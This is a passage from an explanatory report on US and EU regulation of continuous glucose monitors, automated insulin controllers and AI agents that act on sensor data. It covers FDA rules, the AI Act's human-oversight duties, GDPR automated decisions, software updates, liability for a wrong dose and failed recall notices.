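The lower end of a 95% confidence interval must exceed these figures, so scoring just above them isn't enough. The sensor must never show low glucose when blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL, or a reading above 180 when blood glucose is low. No more than 1% of readings may show a clear rise during a rapid fall, or the reverse.

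The rule sets no limit on MARD. It addresses large errors and wrong trends, which MARD can hide, but not a steady bias. The hypothetical sensor B, which always read 12.5% too high, would pass all these accuracy tests.

Some sensors that meet the rule are still not meant for automated pumps. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists them in a separate category, in which the user has to make each treatment decision.

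### What a controller has to prove

The rule for controllers, 21 CFR 862.1356, followed the FDA's review of Tandem's Control-IQ in 2019. According to the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the maker needs clinical data from the people who will use the device and a study showing that they can use it safely. The controller must keep treatment safe when it loses its connection or receives data outside the expected range. Unless the FDA agrees to an exception, the controller may take readings only from sensors cleared under the sensor rule and control only pumps cleared to accept commands from another device.

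The rule lets different companies supply the sensor, algorithm and pump. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm under it. Two months later the agency cleared Medtronic software that pauses insulin before a predicted blood sugar low and has no screen or buttons of its own, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026).

Each company could blame the others when something goes wrong, so the rule requires the controller's maker to agree with them in advance on who will handle complaints, report injuries and investigate. The controller must also record its commands, faults, alarms and lost connections. However, the minimum list of records doesn't include the glucose reading behind each command, which an investigator would need most after a wrong dose.

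The FDA also gives general advice on devices that automatically adjust treatment based on body measurements. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers design, laboratory and animal testing, and labelling. Its recommendations aren't binding, unlike the special controls. According to RegDesk, a regulatory information service, the terms it defines include "automation bias" (trusting automated information without checking it) and "complacency" (monitoring a device less carefully because it seems reliable).

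### Wellness sensors and dosing advice

In January 2026 the FDA revised two policies for products at the edge of medical regulation. Under one of them, *General Wellness* (2026), a device that estimates glucose without piercing the skin may avoid medical-device requirements if its maker intends it only for wellness. The device must not guide treatment or replace a cleared device, and any clinical-looking values it gives must be validated. The policy doesn't endorse such products, and the FDA's 2024 warning about watches and rings that claim to measure glucose shows why validation matters.

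A sensor with a filament under the skin doesn't qualify as low-risk, however it is advertised. The guidance gives the example of a microneedle patch for people without diabetes who want to see how food affects them. The patch is meant for wellness, but it pierces the skin, so it isn't low-risk. Dexcom's over-the-counter Stelo is also a regulated device. The FDA cleared it for adults who don't use insulin, and it gives no low-glucose warnings, according to eWeek's *How AI Reads CGM Data and Why Health Claims Remain Limited* (2026).

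A dosing adviser is also a medical device. The law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions, but this rarely helps companies that work with glucose sensors. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a "pattern" of measurements, and the FDA counts repeated CGM readings as a pattern in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It doesn't cover advice to patients either. The guidance's examples of software that isn't exempt include an app that calculates a patient's bolus from food, glucose and planned activity, and software that checks CGM readings every 30 minutes and warns a doctor about possible lows.

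Welldoc's BlueStar advises patients on insulin doses using readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The FDA (2023) placed BlueStar's dose calculator in the insulin therapy adjustment category.

### A chatbot with access to a sensor

A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its maker may not intend it for any medical use. In January 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said of tools like ChatGPT that simply provide information, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. His remarks suggest that the FDA will tolerate some wrong answers from a chatbot, but they do not exempt a company that sells one for dosing insulin.

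If a company markets an agent that reads a CGM and recommends doses, the agent is a dosing adviser. If it also controls the pump, it is a glycaemic controller and needs the same kind of evidence as Control-IQ. DiabAgent's tests on simulated patients would not be enough, because the rule requires clinical data.

The agent that cancels a pizza falls in between. The FDA's wellness policy allows software that records what people eat for weight management and alerts them or their family to unhealthy eating. But the pizza agent acts on CGM readings, using a clinical threshold of 180 mg/dL. If a company sold it to people with diabetes as a way to control their glucose, it would probably be a medical device.

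Someone could also follow a tutorial to connect a chatbot to their own sensor, much as people build their own insulin-dosing systems. The FDA's premarket rules apply mainly to companies that sell devices, so perhaps no one has to test the combination. A bad dose would be as dangerous as one from a commercial product, but the chatbot's maker never intended it to set doses.

### European device law

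The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin dosing adviser could therefore be class IIb or III.

The EU's Rule 22 puts devices in class III when a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. Automated insulin delivery is therefore in the EU's highest class, while the US places most new controllers in its middle one. The two systems' classes aren't equivalent, though, and the American special controls are detailed. In the EU, an independent assessor called a notified body must review devices in class IIa and above.

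### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties when a medical device uses AI and needs a notified body's review. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Basal-IQ's rule for stopping insulin would therefore probably fall outside the Act, while AIDANET's neural network would fall within it. Model-predictive control is harder to classify because people wrote its equations but the software searches for the dose.

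Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, resist automation bias, and ignore or override its output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy, so the article doesn't require a person to approve all 288 daily insulin calculations.

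Article 14 isn't straightforward to apply to an insulin pump. It refers to reversing an output, which is impossible once insulin is under the skin, and a sleeping wearer can't press a stop button. The pump's maker would have to provide most of the oversight beforehand, through dose limits the wearer understands and alarms that can wake them. A "safe halt" can't simply mean stopping all insulin, because a long stop can cause ketoacidosis.

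The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to trained people. This duty applies to a hospital but not to someone using a pump at home, because the Act exempts personal use from such duties. Oversight at home therefore depends largely on the maker's design and instructions.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready. The European Commission had proposed tying the start date to when these were finished, but the final law sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus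 on AI* (2026).

The rules may change again before 2028. The Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Until the new duties start, the Medical Device Regulation still requires makers to control risks and show that their devices are safe.

The insurer in the earlier example could have to comply sooner, because the Act treats AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance as high-risk in its own right. The duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027.

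### When a decision is fully automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Stricter limits apply to health data such as glucose readings, for which a company would normally need explicit consent and suitable safeguards.

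An insulin dose that could cause a seizure plainly has a significant effect on the user, so a pump might fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a company processes the readings. But the article was written for decisions such as loan refusals. Its safeguards include the rights to have a person at the company intervene and to contest the decision, which are of little use to someone whose glucose is already falling. For insulin, device law and a working override offer much better protection.

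Article 22 fits the insurer's discount far better. If software withdrew the discount because a customer's glucose was often above 140 mg/dL, the customer could object that the readings came from a biased sensor and ask a person to reconsider. Article 22 could apply even if the software only produced a health score. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

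### When the software changes

A regulator reviews one version of a product, but the company may update the software many times afterward. In the US, a maker generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Reviewing every update would delay fixes and improvements, while allowing any update without review would make the original review almost meaningless.

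In 2022 Congress created a compromise called the predetermined change control plan. A device's maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without submitting a new application each time.

If a company wants to retrain the neural network in its insulin controller every year, its plan might require each new version to pass a fixed set of simulations and a small clinical study, with no increase in time with glucose below 70 mg/dL and no change to the dose limits. Raising the maximum dose from 3 units to 5 would fall outside this plan and probably need a new review. The tests should also assess patient groups separately, because a new version could improve average results while harming adolescents.

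A device's behaviour can change without a change to its software. When the MiniMed 670G recalculates a wearer's daily insulin needs, it uses a formula that the FDA has already reviewed. If an agent is built on another company's language model, however, the supplier may replace the model while the agent's own code stays the same. The agent's maker would need to keep the agent on one version of the model and test any replacement before patients used it.

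The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Under device law, notified bodies also have to approve changes that could affect the safety of a device they have certified.

### Tracing one wrong dose

In the earlier example of a false reading, the controller gave 2.2 units of insulin instead of 0.8 because the sensor showed 220 mg/dL when the wearer's glucose was 150. If the wearer then had a seizure, any of five parties might be responsible.

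| Party | Possible fault | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker | A manufacturing defect, or no warning about a drug that affects readings | The sensor, its batch number and a blood test from the same time |
| Algorithm developer | A full dose based on one implausible reading | The readings, commands and software version |
| Pump maker | The pump delivered more than the 2.2 units ordered | Delivery records and the pump itself |
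| Prescriber | Unsafe settings or poor training | Clinic notes and the settings history |
| User | An extra bolus, or ignoring a clear warning | Bolus and alarm records |

Quite possibly, none of them broke a rule. The reading was 47% too high, but the FDA's sensor rule allows a small share of readings to be off by more than 40%. The algorithm may have calculated the dose exactly as designed. The wearer could still argue that the design was defective because there was a safer alternative, such as giving only 60% of the correction.

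American companies usually meet their duty to warn about a prescription device by informing the prescriber, who is supposed to tell the patient what matters. If the company gave a clear warning and the clinic didn't explain it, the clinic may bear more of the liability. Courts in many states also reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, for example by taking an extra dose of insulin while ignoring what was still active from earlier doses.

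Whether an American patient can sue may depend on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a failed pacemaker wire that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most state-law claims over devices that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Patients can still sue over these devices if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

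The original MiniMed 670G had premarket approval, while Control-IQ and the Omnipod 5 algorithm are class II devices. Someone injured by one of the newer systems may therefore have a better chance in court, even though the older system went through a stricter review. But a company could argue that the special controls for these newer systems are specific enough to block some claims.

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wires could fracture and produce electrical noise, which the defibrillator could mistake for a dangerous heart rhythm. Some patients received painful, unnecessary shocks. Many sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because the device had premarket approval. The same month as the ruling, Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million to settle Sprint Fidelis lawsuits, without admitting liability. The litigation ended without a trial verdict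 on who was responsible for the false signals.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that a product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable, the person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

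The directive also stops makers from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract, so a signature like the one the Norwegian pump user offered would not protect a company whose product was defective. A court could still reduce the compensation if the user's own choice contributed to the harm. Free software developed outside any business is exempt, so someone injured by a self-built system may have nobody to claim from.

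### Recall notices that don't arrive

A recall can change who is responsible for the next injury. A user has no reason to suspect a faulty sensor before the notice, but afterwards the company can argue that it told them to stop using the sensor. This argument is fair only if the user received the warning and could understand it.

*Missed Recall Warnings*, by the American patient safety organisation ECRI, gives several reasons why warnings fail to reach people at home. The company may have an old address, or a spam filter may catch the email. People can miss a notice in an app among routine alerts, especially if their device sounds several times a day. Those who do see the warning may struggle to find the serial number or to understand what to do and how soon.

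Doctors may not know about the recall either, especially if the patient gets supplies from another company. ECRI also warns that people who trust an automated system may be less likely to question a reading or take over. It recommends plain language, step-by-step instructions, repeated messages through several channels, and reminders from clinics and suppliers.

ECRI explains how the recall system can fail but doesn't estimate how many people miss recall notices. Its explanation is plausible, since recalls like the one for the FreeStyle Libre 3 relied on users to check individual serial numbers.

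Software could do much of the recall checking for connected devices. An app that can identify a sensor's serial number could compare it with the recall list when the user starts the sensor, and warn them before a pump acts on the sensor's readings. The app should not block the sensor without warning, because a person with no replacement could lose both their readings and their low-glucose alarms overnight. It should tell them to use a blood glucose meter and switch the pump to its fallback mode until they have a new sensor.
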